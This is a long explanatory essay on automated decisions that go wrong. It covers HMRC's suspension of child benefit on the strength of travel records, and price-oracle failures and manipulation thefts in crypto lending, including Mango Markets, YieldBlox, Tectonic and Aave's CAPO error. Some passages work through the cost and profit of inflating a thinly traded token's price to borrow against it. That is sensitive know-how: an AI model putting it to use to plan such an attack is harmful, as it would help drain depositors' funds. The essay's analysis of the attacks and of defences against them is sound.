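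For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It asked for return tickets, a letter from the school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. A family that had cancelled its trip would have struggled to provide a return ticket.

HMRC ended payments to families who did not reply. It classed each of the pilot's 3,656 enquiries as eligible or ineligible, so the ineligible group must include families who never answered as well as families proven to have emigrated. HMRC used the resulting 61% success rate to justify suspending payments immediately in the full rollout.

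After the complaints in October 2025, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. It found 38% of matches ineligible in the rollout, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC says the calls made it easier to pass. The earlier paperwork may also have prevented some entitled parents from proving their eligibility. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and HMRC could test them by investigating a random sample of the people who never replied and of those who cleared themselves by telephone.

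In Australia, 88% of people with unlawful debts paid at least part of them. An official could easily have taken these repayments as admissions that they owed the money, though many people probably paid because they no longer had their old payslips or feared debt collectors. Uncontested errors also look like success in the accounts. HMRC tracked losses prevented and non-compliant claims, so both figures improved when an eligible family gave up.

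HMRC points out that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in total compensation, to 51 people. This is weak evidence that the suspensions did little harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated.

### Notice, a second record and appeal

HMRC still has good reason to check travel records. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, and the obvious alternative, regularly asking all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility, would burden far more people. The National Audit Office also urged HMRC not to let the experience deter it from trying new methods.

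Giving notice before stopping payments would have reduced that saving only slightly. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £195 a month. If all 9,010 ineligible families had two children and received one extra month, the cost would be about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings, and HMRC could try to recover it. The 14,156 eligible families would have had a month to answer before losing any money. Because child benefit is paid in small amounts, notice is easier to justify than it would be for a large payment that the recipient could disappear with.

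Since March 2026, HMRC has given families a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision. It has restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys, excluded people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland and shortened the forms.

The payroll check works because employment records do not depend on airline data, much as radar gave missile officers a check that did not depend on their satellites. But it cannot clear parents who are self-employed or who stay at home with a baby, so people without an employer make up a larger share of the remaining false matches.

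Human review is less useful if the reviewer has only the data the computer used. In Michigan, cases with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, though some of that gap may come from differences between the cases. In 72% of the staff cases that the agency overturned, the original decision had relied on averaged quarterly wages, so staff had often accepted the same mistaken figure that the computer used. HMRC says that its staff, not software, made every suspension, but without the payroll check they had little evidence beyond the travel match.

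An appeal usually brings in new evidence only for the person who appeals. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government went on using it against everyone else. Appeals protect other people only if somebody counts the successful ones and can stop the scheme when there are too many. Appeals also need to be heard before the harm occurs. The same would apply to a company appealing against an order to shut down an AI model.

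The careful version of HMRC's check is much slower. From late April 2026, HMRC opened 100 enquiries a week, or about 5,200 a year. Its savings forecast assumed about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, or 15,000 a year. To meet the forecast, HMRC will have to speed up, so it will need to notice problems early. In 2025, calls from affected families rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped at the end of the month.

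## Loans that are liquidated automatically on one price

When the reported price of a borrower's collateral falls too low, a blockchain lending program lets anyone pay off part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount. The transaction normally stands even if the price was wrong. The program has no staff to correct the error, whereas HMRC's staff could restore a family's child benefit once they saw that they had stopped it by mistake. Aave, the largest of these lenders, held about $26 billion in deposits in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *A $285 Million Crypto Hack and Falling Rates Rock DeFi World* (2026).

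### Lending without a lender

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It can also hold programs, which run as written whenever someone sends them a transaction. A lending program manages a pool of crypto tokens. Depositors earn interest on the tokens they put in, and borrowers pay interest on the tokens they take out.

The program has only a borrower's account number, so it can't check his income or take him to court. It therefore lends only against collateral worth more than the loan. *Liquidations*, an analysis of the lending program Compound up to September 2020, calls this margin a key safety component. Borrowers accept it because they get money to spend or invest without selling tokens they expect to rise in value.

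The margin can disappear when prices change, so the program calculates a health factor for each loan:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) / debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that counts towards covering the debt. Nobody else can take the collateral unless the health factor falls below 1, at which point anyone may liquidate the loan.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether, the main token of the Ethereum blockchain, at $2,000 each and borrows $12,000. With a liquidation threshold of 80%, the health factor is

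(10 × $2,000 × 0.8) / $12,000 = 1.33.

It reaches 1 if ether falls to $1,500. The collateral would then still be worth $15,000, which is $3,000 more than the debt. That margin leaves time for someone to sell the collateral before it is worth less than the loan.

If ether falls to $1,450, the health factor is 0.97. A liquidator might repay half the debt, $6,000, and receive $6,480 worth of ether, including an 8% bonus. The borrower loses $480, and the remaining loan has a health factor of about 1.07. Traders run automated programs that look for such loans and compete for the bonus, so a borrower may have no time to add collateral.

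If the reported price of $1,450 was an error and ether was still worth $2,000, the liquidator's 4.47 ether would be worth about $8,940, and the borrower would lose about $2,940 instead of $480. The false price causes a liquidation that should not happen and also gives the liquidator too much ether.

The program can't look up prices on a website. Every computer that checks the blockchain reruns the same program and has to get the same answer, but a website might give each of them a slightly different price. A service called an oracle first has to write a single price into the blockchain's record. *Coinbase & The Oracle*, from Rekt, a site that covers crypto thefts, compares two common sources of prices. Prices from outside exchanges such as Coinbase usually arrive more slowly, and users have to trust whoever posts them. Prices from exchanges that run on the blockchain itself are always current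 but easy to manipulate.

### What it costs to move a price

A manipulator can push down the price of collateral so that sound loans look unsafe, then liquidate them and collect the bonus at the borrowers' expense. Pushing up the price of the token that borrowers owe also triggers false liquidations, because it makes their debts look larger.

When the price of collateral is pushed up, loans that should be liquidated are not, and depositors bear the losses. A borrower whose loan is due for liquidation can prevent it by buying enough of the collateral token to hold up its price. An attacker can also deposit nearly worthless tokens, borrow against their inflated price and never repay.

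Pushing prices down earns a manipulator only a small part of the loans that were already near the threshold, and other liquidators compete for it. The largest thefts have pushed prices up instead, probably because the attacker can then borrow everything in the pool against the overpriced collateral. The program liquidates the attacker's loan once the price drops again, but by then the collateral no longer covers the debt. In March 2026 an attacker inflated the price of a token called THE on the lending program Venus. The forced liquidation left about $2.15 million unpaid, according to the security company BlockSec (2026).

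Moving a price is cheap when few people trade the token. Many tokens trade on automated exchanges, where a pool holds some of the token and some dollars, and the price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens. In the commonest design, every trade leaves the two numbers multiplied together unchanged. If the pool starts with $10,000 and 10,000 tokens, the price is $1, and multiplying that price by m requires a purchase of

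$10,000 × (√m − 1).

Raising the price tenfold therefore takes about $21,600. The pool then holds about $31,600 and 3,160 tokens, and the last price is $10. In a pool a thousand times larger, the same move would take $21.6 million.

If the attacker has already bought 100,000 tokens at about $1 each, they appear to be worth $1 million at the new price. If the lending program lends half the value of collateral, the attacker can borrow $500,000 and abandon the tokens. After subtracting the $100,000 spent on collateral and the $21,600 spent on moving the price, the profit is about $378,000. The profit is higher if the attacker can sell the last purchase back before other traders react, because moving the price then costs little more than the exchange's fees.

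Deep markets protect against price manipulation only if the lending program uses their prices. A token may trade in large amounts on ten exchanges, but if the oracle takes its price from one small exchange, an attacker only has to move the price there.

### Compound and the price of Dai

Dai is a token designed to stay at $1. On 26 November 2020 it briefly rose by 30% on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's prices, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*. Many Compound users had borrowed Dai, so their debts grew with its price. If a borrower owed 650 Dai against $1,000 of another dollar token, with a threshold of 75%, the rise would have reduced the health factor from 1.15 to 0.89.

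The Block counted $88.4 million of liquidations on Compound from blockchain records and considered the $103 million reported by the tracking site LoanScan inaccurate. According to Bitpush, 124 users lost collateral. In the largest liquidation, a liquidator repaid 46.2 million Dai for a borrower who had borrowed Dai against Dai collateral, and took 49.8 million Dai in return. The borrower lost the difference of 3.6 million Dai, which went to the liquidator as a bonus of about 8%.

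Borrowers with other collateral did worse. With Dai priced at $1.30, a liquidator who repaid 1,000 Dai of a borrower's debt was credited with repaying $1,300 and could take about $1,400 of collateral. Once Dai returned to $1, the repaid debt would have been worth only $1,000, so the borrower had lost about $400.

Compound also used a second source, checking that Coinbase's price was within 20% of an average from Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the blockchain. But Dai's price had jumped on Uniswap too, so the check did not stop the liquidations. The two prices were never independent, because traders buy on whichever exchange is cheaper and sell on the other until the gap closes.

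People disagreed about whether anyone had moved the price deliberately. Rekt called the cause unclear, but estimated that about 100,000 Dai could have shifted the orders on Coinbase, while liquidations of this size carried roughly $7 million in bonuses. That is a motive, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Ether was also falling that day, so borrowers who owed Dai elsewhere had good reason to buy Dai at almost any price and repay their loans before losing their collateral. Some Ethereum users therefore argued that $1.30 was a real market price.

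The liquidations were false triggers whether the buyers were panicking or cheating, because the borrowers' loans were fully covered at the price Dai had before the spike and returned to afterwards. But the program could not predict that the price would fall back. If it had waited and Dai had stayed at $1.30, depositors could have been left with loans worth more than the collateral.

Compound's users then voted on whether to compensate the borrowers with 8% of the value liquidated. Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails* reports that the proposal lost by a wide margin and that most people seemed to think the system had worked as designed. The payment would have roughly covered the liquidators' ordinary bonus, but not the extra collateral they took because of the inflated price.

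### Mango Markets and its court case

In October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program, by pushing up the price of MNGO, its thinly traded token. He first used two accounts to trade with himself in contracts whose value followed that price, so one account would gain whatever the other lost. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges that supplied Mango's price. The account that had bet on a rise now showed a huge profit on paper, which he used as collateral to borrow other people's tokens from Mango.

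Eisenberg returned $67 million and maintained that his actions were legal, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside all three verdicts, though not all for the same reason.

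The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. An American criminal trial must be held where an essential part of the crime happened. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York the government offered. A contractor for AscendEX, one of the exchanges Eisenberg used, had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw his MNGO because of the false price. The judge held that neither was an essential part of what Eisenberg did. Prosecutors could still retry him on those two charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted.

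The judge acquitted him outright of wire fraud, partly over venue again but also because he found that Eisenberg had told no material lie. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing a button marked "borrow" meant promising to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, because the program had measured it automatically.

Prosecutors appealed the acquittal in a brief of 22 December 2025, described in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep a minimum health ratio until they repaid. They also compare Mango's code to the software that banks use to approve loans, arguing that a person who tricks this software still defrauds the bank.

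### Whether following the code is a defence

Supporters of Eisenberg's position argue that "code is law", meaning that the program's published code is the whole agreement and anything it permits is allowed. This argument has some merit, because the rules were public and depositors chose to accept them. Some presumably liked that no banker could refuse a withdrawal he disapproved of. If a court may later decide that a transaction broke an unwritten rule, a careful trader can no longer tell from the code what is allowed.

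But the code only determines what the program does at a given price. It contains no rule about how people may trade elsewhere to produce that price, just as Polymarket's bet on a Paris thermometer did not make it lawful to heat the thermometer. Judge Subramanian seems to have made a similar distinction. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that he assessed Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market and treated Mango's design as irrelevant to them.

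The acquittal supports "code is law" less than it first appears to. A fraud charge depends on whether somebody was deceived, which is hard to show when a program made the decision and nobody had written down what users were promising. A lending service could remove much of that difficulty by publishing terms. Manipulation charges depend instead on whether somebody created an artificial price, regardless of whether a person or a program relied on it.

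The defence is much stronger for the traders who liquidated Compound's borrowers. If they had no part in moving the price of Dai, they used an offer open to everyone, which the borrowers had accepted when they took out their loans. The unfairness came from the choice of price signal, and punishing the liquidators would not have improved that signal.

### Makina's fund shares

Moving a price in a large market normally takes a lot of money, which someone can borrow through a flash loan. The borrower takes out and repays this loan within a single transaction. If the borrower hasn't repaid by the end, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan itself. The lender can therefore safely lend very large sums to anyone, without collateral.

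On 20 January 2026, an attacker used a flash loan of 280 million USDC, a dollar token, to exploit the investment service Makina (The Block, *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit*, 2026). Makina valued its token DUSD, a share in a fund, using figures from other exchange pools, which a large enough trade could briefly change. The attacker made such trades to raise the reported value of a share, and collected the difference from a pool that traded DUSD for USDC. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* (2026) puts the loss at 1,299 ether, or about $4.13 million, below the first estimates of $5 million.

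No loan went unpaid, since the flash loan was repaid at once. The people who lost money had supplied tokens to the exchange pool. The pool still had the same weakness as a lending program, because it paid out based on a reported value that the recipient could change. According to ForkLog (2026), most of the proceeds ended up with a builder, a specialist who orders transactions on the blockchain and can profit from doing so. The attacker may have kept very little.

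Makina had been through six audits, according to Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026), but the scope document for one of them excluded losses from this kind of price manipulation. An auditor who checks only whether code does what its designers intended can approve a program like this one, so someone also has to ask how much it would cost to feed the program a false price.

### YieldBlox's Treasury token

The YieldBlox theft a month later needed no large loan, because hardly anyone was trading the collateral. YieldBlox ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain that accepted a token called USTRY as collateral. USTRY was backed by US government debt, worth a little over $1, and about as safe as any collateral in crypto. But the only firm that regularly offered to buy and sell it on Stellar's exchange had withdrawn, and nobody had traded it there in the 15 minutes before the attack, according to Halborn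 (2026). Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar* reports that hourly trading had been below $1.

Shortly after midnight UTC on 22 February 2026, the attacker made one trade at nearly 100 times the usual price. The oracle, Reflector, averaged trades over five minutes, but this was the only trade in that window, so its price became the average. The false price lasted through two updates in a row, according to *73% Quarantined* by Blockaid, a security company that took part in the response. The attacker deposited about 153,000 USTRY, worth about $160,000, which the pool valued at $16 million, according to Rekt's *Yieldblox* (2026). Halborn estimates that the attacker took $10.2 million in other tokens.

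Reflector insisted that it had "quoted correct prices", which was true in the narrow sense that someone had traded USTRY at that price. But a lender needs to know how much it could get by selling the collateral, and one tiny trade in an otherwise empty market can't show that. Anyone who looked at the price would have rejected it, because a claim on government debt does not become a hundred times more valuable in five minutes. The pool's rules, however, set no limit on such jumps.

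BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator, who had chosen this price source, rather than the lending software the pool used. That seems right, because the software let each operator choose its own collateral and price sources, and the oracle published prices as specified. Only the operator could have noticed that combining the two was dangerous.

### Getting the money back

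The people who run the Stellar network's main computers froze about $7.5 million of the stolen tokens, roughly three-quarters of the loss. Script3, which developed YieldBlox, promised to compensate the pool's depositors in full, according to QuillAudits (2026).

The operators of another blockchain, Cronos, went further in August 2026. An attacker had raised the price of TONIC, the token of the lending program Tectonic, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes and borrowed an estimated $75 million against it. According to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), the amount borrowed was 245 times the value of all the TONIC traded in the previous week. Cronos has at most 100 validators, the operators who approve its transactions, and they stopped the entire blockchain within minutes. The next day they restarted it from a point before the attack. This returned about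 $69 million to where it had been, but about $6 million had already moved to Ethereum, which they did not control.

Restarting a blockchain from an earlier point cancels honest payments along with the theft. It also depends on a group small enough to agree quickly. If that group can reverse a theft in a day, a government or a large investor could pressure it to reverse a legitimate transaction. Thousands of independent operators would be harder to pressure, but it would also be harder to get them to agree to reverse a theft.

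Tectonic would have lost little lending by refusing TONIC as collateral. Users deposited only $25,997 of it in all of August, and Tectonic lent 20% of the value of such collateral, so those deposits supported about $5,200 of borrowing. Accepting TONIC exposed pools containing more than $100 million to the price of a token that almost nobody traded.

### What the loss counts include

TRM Labs recorded 32 price-manipulation attacks from January to the end of August 2026, more than in any previous full year. It defines them as cases where someone moves a token's market price and then uses that price against a program that relies on it. TRM did not publish a list of the 32, but it ranks Tectonic third among all such thefts, behind Mango and the exchange Cetus, which attackers hit in May 2025. This suggests that TRM does not count Drift Protocol, which lost about $285 million in April 2026.

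Drift is a borderline case. The attacker invented a token, traded it back and forth to give it a price near $1 and used it as collateral. But TRM concluded that the critical failures were that the attacker had tricked people who held signing keys for the program and that changes to its rules could take effect with no waiting period. Including Drift would add far more stolen money to the category than Tectonic, Makina and YieldBlox together.

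Other trackers define price manipulation differently. CryptoRank counts 13 price-manipulation incidents and $65 million in losses for the year to January 2026. The Cetus loss fell within that year and, by TRM's ranking, was larger than Tectonic's $75 million, so CryptoRank must have classified it as something else. Comparing 13 incidents with 32 would therefore greatly exaggerate the increase.

Recovered money causes a similar problem. BlockSec's *~$23M Lost* (2026) gives a total of $22.7 million for five incidents in the week of the Tectonic attack, including Tectonic and about $8.7 million from the lending program Moonwell. BlockSec must have left out most of what Cronos restored, so its figure is closer to the amount that stayed lost, while TRM's $75 million is the amount taken.

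The trend within TRM's data is more reliable, provided TRM has not changed its definition. Price manipulation grew from one in 17 hacks in 2022 to about one in eight in 2026, while its share of the money stolen stayed flat. The average manipulation is therefore about half as large, relative to the average hack, as it was in 2022. Attackers may have moved on to smaller programs that accept thinly traded tokens, but better detection of small cases could produce the same pattern.

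Since TRM's definition requires an attacker, its count can't show how often borrowers lose collateral to a bad price that nobody set on purpose.

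## How price feeds were protected, and how the protections failed

Designers protect price feeds from manipulation by combining many reports, averaging prices over time, limiting how fast a price can change, keeping a second feed in reserve or giving people time to object. All of these safeguards also delay or distort some true prices. Borrowers sometimes lose their collateral because a safeguard produced a false price, and a lender that learns of a crash too late can lose as much as one that acts on a false price.

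### The median of many reports

Chainlink, the dominant oracle service, gets each price from a group of separate computers called nodes. It uses 31 nodes for the dollar price of ether. Each node looks up the price in its own data source, signs it and sends it to the node leading that round. The leader compiles the prices into a list, and a program on the blockchain uses the median, the middle value.

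A few absurd answers hardly affect a median. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which two nodes priced ether at about $27 billion while the others reported between $3,862 and $3,892. The average of all 31 answers would have been about $1.7 billion, but the median stayed within the normal range.

Chainlink's design assumes that at most 10 of the 31 nodes are dishonest, the same proportion as in the generals' problem. The leader has to include at least 21 answers, so 10 dishonest nodes can't push the median above the highest honest answer, because that would take at least 11 higher answers.

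Under this guarantee, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest answers, but those can be far apart. Zhai and colleagues collected 84,097 rounds of ether prices from March 2021 to June 2025. They removed the rounds with missing answers, about 13%, and a few dozen with suspicious answers. In one of the remaining rounds, the honest answers ranged from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a gap of 13.13% of the median. The nodes had checked the price at slightly different times and places while the market was moving violently.

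The researchers then simulated what ten colluding nodes could have done in each round. If all ten report a very high price, they move the median up by about seven places in the sorted list on average. They can do more when one of them is the leader, which happens in about a third of rounds. The leader can drop the ten lowest answers from the other nodes and pretend they arrived late. That leaves eleven of those nodes' answers below the ten false ones, so the highest of the eleven becomes the median. With a dishonest leader, the expected error reached 8.47% of the price of ether in the worst round.

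Nobody has observed such an attack, and in nine rounds out of ten the expected error was below 0.5%. But honest nodes' answers differ most when prices are moving fast, which is also when many loans are close to liquidation. During the round with the 13% gap, liquidators took ether from 13 loans on Aave. If colluding nodes had pushed the price down, liquidators could have taken about 152 more ether on average, worth some $490,000, from the borrowers.

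Reducing the share of nodes that collude greatly reduces the error they can cause. In a simulation where the leader could not choose which answers to drop, the largest expected error from inflating the price fell from 7.85% with ten colluders to about 2% with five. To tolerate ten colluders at that lower ratio, Chainlink would have to pay 61 nodes.

Adding nodes doesn't help if most of them copy the same source. If 16 of the 31 buy their prices from one data company, that company's mistake becomes the median, even if every node is honest and every signature is valid. Using two exchanges did not protect Compound's borrowers in 2020 either, because the price of Dai jumped on both.

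### Averaging over time

An oracle can also average the price over a period, so that a manipulator has to hold a false price for longer. Suppose someone multiplies a token's price by ten for one minute, and the oracle averages over 30 minutes. The arithmetic mean is

(29 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 30 = 1.30,

or 30% too high. The geometric mean, which multiplies the 30 prices together and takes the 30th root, is

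10^(1/30) ≈ 1.08,

or 8% too high. A lender that accepts loans of up to 80% of the collateral's value would lend 104% of its true value under the first average and 86% under the second.

The geometric mean protects borrowers from a false crash less well than the arithmetic mean. If the price drops to a tenth of its value for one minute, the arithmetic mean falls by 3% and the geometric mean by about 7%.

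Neither average helps much in a market with hardly any trades, such as the one for YieldBlox's collateral. Even if the oracle had averaged over minutes instead of over trades, the false price could have lasted until somebody else traded.

Averages also lag behind real crashes. Suppose collateral worth $100 backs a $70 loan with a liquidation threshold of 80%, and the collateral loses $1 every minute. Liquidation should start after 12.5 minutes, when the collateral is worth $87.50. A 30-minute arithmetic average doesn't fall to $87.50 until about 27 minutes in, when the collateral is actually worth $72.60. A liquidator who repays the whole loan and expects an 8% bonus needs $75.60 of collateral, so the loan is no longer worth liquidating.

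The lender can allow for this by lending less against the same collateral. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) notes that time-averaged prices usually require more conservative loan limits for this reason. Honest borrowers must then put up more collateral for the same loan, whether or not anyone ever attacks the feed.

### Limits on change and spare feeds

A program can reject any price that has moved too far since the last one. Such a limit would have stopped the YieldBlox theft, but it also rejects a real collapse. Suppose a program lets a price fall by at most 10% an hour, and a $100 token suddenly becomes worth $40. After an hour the program still values it at $90. If the program lends up to 80% of a deposit's value, anyone can buy the token for $40, deposit it, borrow $72 and never repay. The program's price takes nine hours to fall to the token's real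 value.

Limits therefore work best for assets whose true value cannot change suddenly. For a volatile token, the designer has to choose between accepting a sudden crash in the reported price, which may be false, and ignoring it, which may leave depositors with worthless collateral.

A fallback feed takes over when the main one stops or gives a price outside its limits. It protects against outages, but an attacker may be able to force the switch. If it costs $10 million to move the main price, $100,000 to interrupt the main feed and $50,000 to move the fallback price, the attack costs only $150,000, because the attacker doesn't need to move the main price. The designer could suspend liquidations instead of switching feeds, but then depositors bear the losses if prices fall while the main feed is down.

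### Time to object

Some oracles publish a proposed answer and wait to see whether anyone disputes it. Polymarket, which also took the bets on Paris temperatures, settles many of its markets through an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a $750 bond (CoinDesk, 2025), and others then have two hours to challenge it with a bond of their own (Fortune, 2024). The outcome stands unless someone challenges it. Owners of UMA's tokens vote on challenged outcomes, and those with more tokens have more voting power.

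Most outcomes are obvious, so this method is cheap and needs no permanent staff of judges. The two-hour wait is harmless for a bet on an election that has already ended, but it would make the method useless for ordinary liquidations, because collateral can lose most of its value in that time.

In March 2025 a Polymarket market held about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March the market's odds of "yes" rose from 9% to 100%, although nobody had announced an agreement. Someone challenged the proposed "yes", but token holders voted to uphold it. Polymarket admitted the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

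Many users suspected one large token holder. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about 25% of the votes. If that is right, the person had great influence but no majority, so many other voters must also have chosen "yes". They may have been mistaken, followed the largest holder or read the market's rules differently.

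Even if nobody cheated in this case, voters can have an incentive to cheat, because they can also bet on the outcome and their tokens keep most of their value after a dishonest vote unless people lose confidence in the oracle. A dispute period protects against a careless or dishonest proposal only if the people who decide the dispute gain more from a right answer than a wrong one. Weighting votes by tokens doesn't ensure this, because anyone with enough at stake can buy more tokens.

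### The safeguard that lowered Aave's price

On 10 March 2026 Aave liquidated healthy loans because of a limit on how much a price feed could change. The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ether earning rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. One wstETH is worth a growing amount of stETH, a token whose price stays close to that of ether. This exchange rate rises by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a sudden jump almost certainly means an error or manipulation.

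Aave therefore put a cap on the rate, using a system called CAPO, short for Correlated Asset Price Oracle. It starts from an earlier exchange rate, the snapshot ratio, and allows for some growth since the snapshot date:

cap = snapshot ratio × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the snapshot)

Aave uses the reported rate or the cap, whichever is lower. Somebody has to update the snapshot from time to time, or the allowance for growth becomes so large that the cap no longer has any effect.

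Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, had just given this job to an automated program. The program's first update went wrong, as the company explained the same day in a *Post-Mortem*. The program tried to replace the old snapshot ratio of about 1.1572 with the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282. But the code on the blockchain allowed the ratio to rise by only 3% every three days, so it went up to 1.1919. The snapshot's date had no such limit and was set to seven days earlier.

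The new snapshot therefore had a recent date but a ratio that was too low. Seven days of allowed growth raised the cap only to about 1.1939, while the true rate was about 1.229. Aave used the cap, so it valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

An error of 2.85% would be harmless for most loans. But Aave let people borrow up to 93% of their collateral's value when they borrowed ether against wstETH, because the two prices normally move together. The liquidation threshold for these loans was 95%. A loan of 93 ether against wstETH worth 100 ether changed as follows:

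| | Correct rate | Capped rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value of the collateral | 100 | 97.15 |
| Amount that counts towards the debt (95%) | 95 | 92.29 |
| Debt | 93 | 93 |
| Health factor | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The collateral was still worth 7 ether more than the loan, so depositors were in no danger. But anyone could now repay the debt and take collateral at the false price. With the 1% bonus, someone who repaid 10 ether received wstETH that Aave valued at 10.1 ether. It was actually worth about 10.4 ether, so three-quarters of the gain came from the pricing error.

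Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Chaos Labs valued it at $26 million, while Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* gives almost $27 million. Most of that value went to repay the borrowers' own debts, so they lost about 512 ether, or roughly $1 million.

Rekt's *Aave* describes an update that went from input to execution within one block, with no human review. LlamaRisk also assessed risk for Aave, and its *Post-Mortem* reports that its staff noticed the liquidations within minutes. Chaos Labs then cut new borrowing of wstETH to almost nothing, because people could have borrowed it too cheaply at the false price, and corrected the snapshot by hand. According to a later statement by LlamaRisk (2026), the price was too low for more than four hours in all.

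### Who should have caught it

Chaos Labs first called the failure a configuration problem and denied any flaw in the design of the cap or its own program. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, in a reply to questions from Aave's users, accepted responsibility for running the oracle but described the failure as a narrow edge case. Nobody had updated the snapshot ratio for over a year, so it needed to rise by 6.1%, and ordinary weekly updates would never have reached the 3% limit.

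LlamaRisk answered that the limit was a known, fixed part of the code and that the program should have calculated updates that stayed within it. This is the stronger argument. The ratio's age was also public, and a program's first update after a long gap is an obvious time to expect a large change.

LlamaRisk proposed that before sending any update, an automated program should simulate it on a copy of the blockchain and check that the new cap is above the current exchange rate. This check would have stopped the mistaken update, because the new cap was 1.1939 and the exchange rate was 1.229. LlamaRisk also wanted an independent review before Aave gave any program control over a setting. The reviewers would ask what happens if the program sends the most extreme values the code allows, which would cover mistakes nobody had thought to simulate.

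LlamaRisk's other main proposal was to co-sign important changes. Requiring two signatures makes a bad update less likely but a late one more likely. The second signature helps only if the signer checks the result separately, which CrowdStrike's validator did not do. LlamaRisk complained that it could not inspect the code that produced Chaos Labs' updates. It was also asking for a larger role, though its technical points apply whoever does the checking.

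A delay would have been another protection. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal to Aave's users, argues for a waiting period between submitting a change and putting it into effect, so that others can inspect it. Since the true rate of wstETH rises by less than 0.1% a week, updating its cap a day late would make almost no difference.

Some users asked for a rule that would pause liquidations after a suspicious fall in the price. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to block manipulation. If an attacker inflated the rate by 30%, a rule that removed the cap whenever it lowered the price would let the inflated rate take effect.

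The two situations look the same if the program compares only the cap with the rate, but they have different causes. In an attack, the reported rate jumps while the cap stays where it was. On 10 March, the rate was steady and an update lowered the cap. Aave could therefore reject any update that would put the cap below the current rate, and the cap would protect against attackers as well as before. Chaos Labs planned a similar check in its own software. If an update came due during an attack, it would fail and the old cap would remain, which is harmless for a day or two.

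### Paying the borrowers back

The day after the error, TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that Aave's treasury refund the borrowers, at a total cost of about 513 ether. Aave had already recovered about 142 ether from one of the blockchain's builders and had 13 ether in liquidation fees. One of the traders later returned nearly 42 ether, which left a net cost of about 317 ether.

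One user supported the refund but objected that if the treasury always pays for a contractor's mistakes, the contractor has no financial reason to be careful. He wanted Chaos Labs to repay the treasury, directly or through deductions from its fees. Refunding borrowers first and settling Chaos Labs' share afterwards would serve both aims. The borrowers had done nothing wrong and should not have to wait while that is settled.

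Chaos Labs announced in April that it was leaving Aave, and its automated updates stopped after 8 April. Each manual change now needs approval from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops the lending program.

By the end of that month, LlamaRisk (2026) was warning of the opposite danger, that many other caps had old snapshots and had become too loose to stop manipulation. The worst case was sUSDe, a token that earns interest on a dollar token called USDe. Its snapshot on Aave's main market was 458 days old, with an allowance of 50% growth a year, so the cap was 52% above the true rate. If someone had inflated the rate to the cap, $100 of sUSDe would have counted as $152. At a liquidation threshold of 94%, it could have supported up to $143 of debt, leaving depositors $43 short.

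These loose caps also weaken one part of Chaos Labs' defence, that CAPO had worked for about two years without a false positive. A cap far above the true rate can't trigger falsely, so that record shows little about what happens when someone tightens the cap. LlamaRisk proposed updating the snapshots and cutting the growth allowance for sUSDe to 11.17%. Aave needed those changes, but each carried a risk like the one in March.

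### Binance's own prices

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, lends to its customers and liquidates their positions when their collateral falls too low. On 10 October 2025 a market-wide crash wiped out a record $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). During the crash, three tokens that customers used as collateral fell much further on Binance than elsewhere.

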